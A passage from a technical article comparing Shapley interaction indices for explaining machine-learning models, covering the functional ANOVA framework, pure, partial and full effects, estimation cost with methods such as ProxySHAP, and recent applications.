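| Shapley–Taylor | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Serial Shapley value | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.74 | 7.87 | 0.11 |
| Shapley values alone | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Faith-Shap has the lowest error by construction, so only the size of the gaps is informative. The n-Shapley values match its error for three features but have nearly three times its error in the AND of ten features, where they predict slightly worse than Shapley values alone. The Shapley interaction index has by far the largest errors in the ANDs, but its scores are not meant to be added up.

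### A framework based on functional ANOVA

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) provides a more general guide for matching methods to questions. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a model as a sum of effects, one for each set of features. The effect of a set S is the model's average output with the features in S fixed, minus the effects of all smaller subsets of S. At any single input, this effect is the Möbius coefficient a(S).

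The framework asks a user four questions:

- Should the explanation cover one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
- Should it score single features, groups as blocks, or interactions?
- How far should it reflect the distribution of the data? A fixed baseline ignores most of it, interventional removal uses part of it, and conditional removal uses all of it.
- How far should larger interactions affect the scores?

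The choice of index also depends on how much of a feature's interactions its effect should include. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish pure, partial and full effects. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero, the pure effect of feature 1 is x₁. Its full effect also includes x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. The Shapley value is a partial effect, which adds half of x₁x₂ and a third of x₁x₂x₃ to x₁.

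For interactions, this narrows the choice of index but does not settle it. The Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give partial scores to pairs at order 2, but the framework does not fix the weights they use. The triple's term contributes 1/3 of its value to the pair {1, 2} under Shapley–Taylor and 1/2 under the other three. The serial Shapley value does not fit the framework's formula because it gives a pair only half of the pair's own coefficient.

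The distinction is still useful in practice because, with a fixed baseline, the pure and full interactions of a pair take four model runs each, while the exact partial score generally requires all 2ⁿ. Together, the two effects also distinguish the four games with equal Shapley values. For a pair, the pure and full effects are 0 and 0 in the additive game, −1 and 0 in the OR, 1 and −1 in the majority game, and 0 and 1 in the AND.

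With more features, the pure and full interactions can both fail to capture what happens in medium-sized contexts. In the majority function of five features, both are zero for every pair, but a pair's derivative is 1 when exactly one other feature is present and −1 when exactly two are.

Fumagalli and colleagues applied the framework to a sentiment model's score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The score was about 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. "But" had a negative pure effect and a positive full effect. At order 2, n-Shapley values were large and positive for the pairs ("bad", "but") and ("but", "enjoyable"). These pair scores may explain the change of sign, since "but" can reverse what comes before it.

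For a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues explained the variance of the predictions instead of a single output. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. They interpret the negative interaction between latitude and longitude as redundancy. If the features were independent, this score would be a variance and could not be negative. The sign therefore reflects the correlation between the features as well as how the model combines them.

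### Cost and recent use

Computing time was once a reason to prefer an index with a fast estimator. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* weakens this reason with a method called ProxySHAP, which runs the model on a sample of feature sets, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs and computes the trees' interactions exactly. The method works for any index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, which includes every interaction index in the first table.

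In tests on 54 datasets, including tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had a lower error than the two best earlier methods, with both few and many model runs. It supports up to ten indices, while earlier methods support at most four. These tests compare ways of estimating scores and do not show which index gives better explanations.

The amount of computation needed can depend more on the order of explanation than on the choice of index. ProxySHAP can correct the errors of its tree model with a second estimate from the same sample. For the Shapley interaction index, the bound on that estimate's variance scales as n^(s−1)/m, where n is the number of features, s ≥ 2 is the size of the interaction, and m is the number of sampled sets. With 30 features and a fixed number of sampled sets, moving from pairs to triples multiplies the bound by 30. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction helped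 with pairs when the sample was large enough, but it could make higher-order scores worse. The ProxySHAP paper mainly recommends the correction for fewer than 30 features.

*TN-SHAP-G*, which explains models of molecules and other graphs, also fits a substitute model. Its Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones after as few as 50 model runs, where a value of 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional. Two sampling methods needed 10 to 100 times as many runs. For pairs, TN-SHAP-G computes the Shapley interaction index. According to the paper, n-Shapley values follow directly from this index, which is a practical reason to compute it first, even for a user who wants complete scores.

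Other recent work also differs in its choice of index:

- *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how the settings of a learning algorithm affect its performance, uses Faith-Shap because it minimises the prediction error by definition. It notes that n-Shapley values have a similar property.
- Kim and Lee also compute Faith-Shap. They object that the Shapley interaction index is not complete and that Shapley–Taylor is not faithful. However, the weights they print for Shapley–Taylor are those of the Shapley interaction index, and would give each pair in the AND of three 1/2 instead of 1/3.
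- Witter and colleagues extend their causal method to the Shapley interaction index to capture the "joint causal impact" of groups. But the index gives a pair zero in the majority game, even though adding both features to the empty set raises the output from 0 to 1. For joint impact, a score based on what the group adds as a block would be a better match.
- *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers several indices and expresses them through Möbius coefficients. It describes Shapley–Taylor as emphasising the largest sets and Faith-Shap as emphasising faithfulness.

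Before choosing an index, a user can also check how much of the model's behaviour an explanation of order ℓ leaves out. *HyperSHAP* uses Faith-Shap to calculate R², a standard measure of fit, for each order. R² never falls as the order increases, and it reaches 1, a perfect fit, when every set has a score. In the applications *HyperSHAP* studied, larger interactions were present but did not dominate.

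*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) likewise measures what remains above a chosen order instead of using one interaction index. It studies features that sparse autoencoders extract from a neural network's internal activity. When each feature is present with probability 1/2, the paper's coefficient for a pair is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction index.

With this sampling, a quarter of the variance of the majority game lies above order 2, compared with a seventh for the AND of three. If no variance lies above order 2, then n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give identical order-2 scores. A small remainder makes close agreement less certain, because with many features nearly all the sampled sets are of medium size, and the remainder barely reflects the small contexts that Shapley–Taylor weights most heavily.
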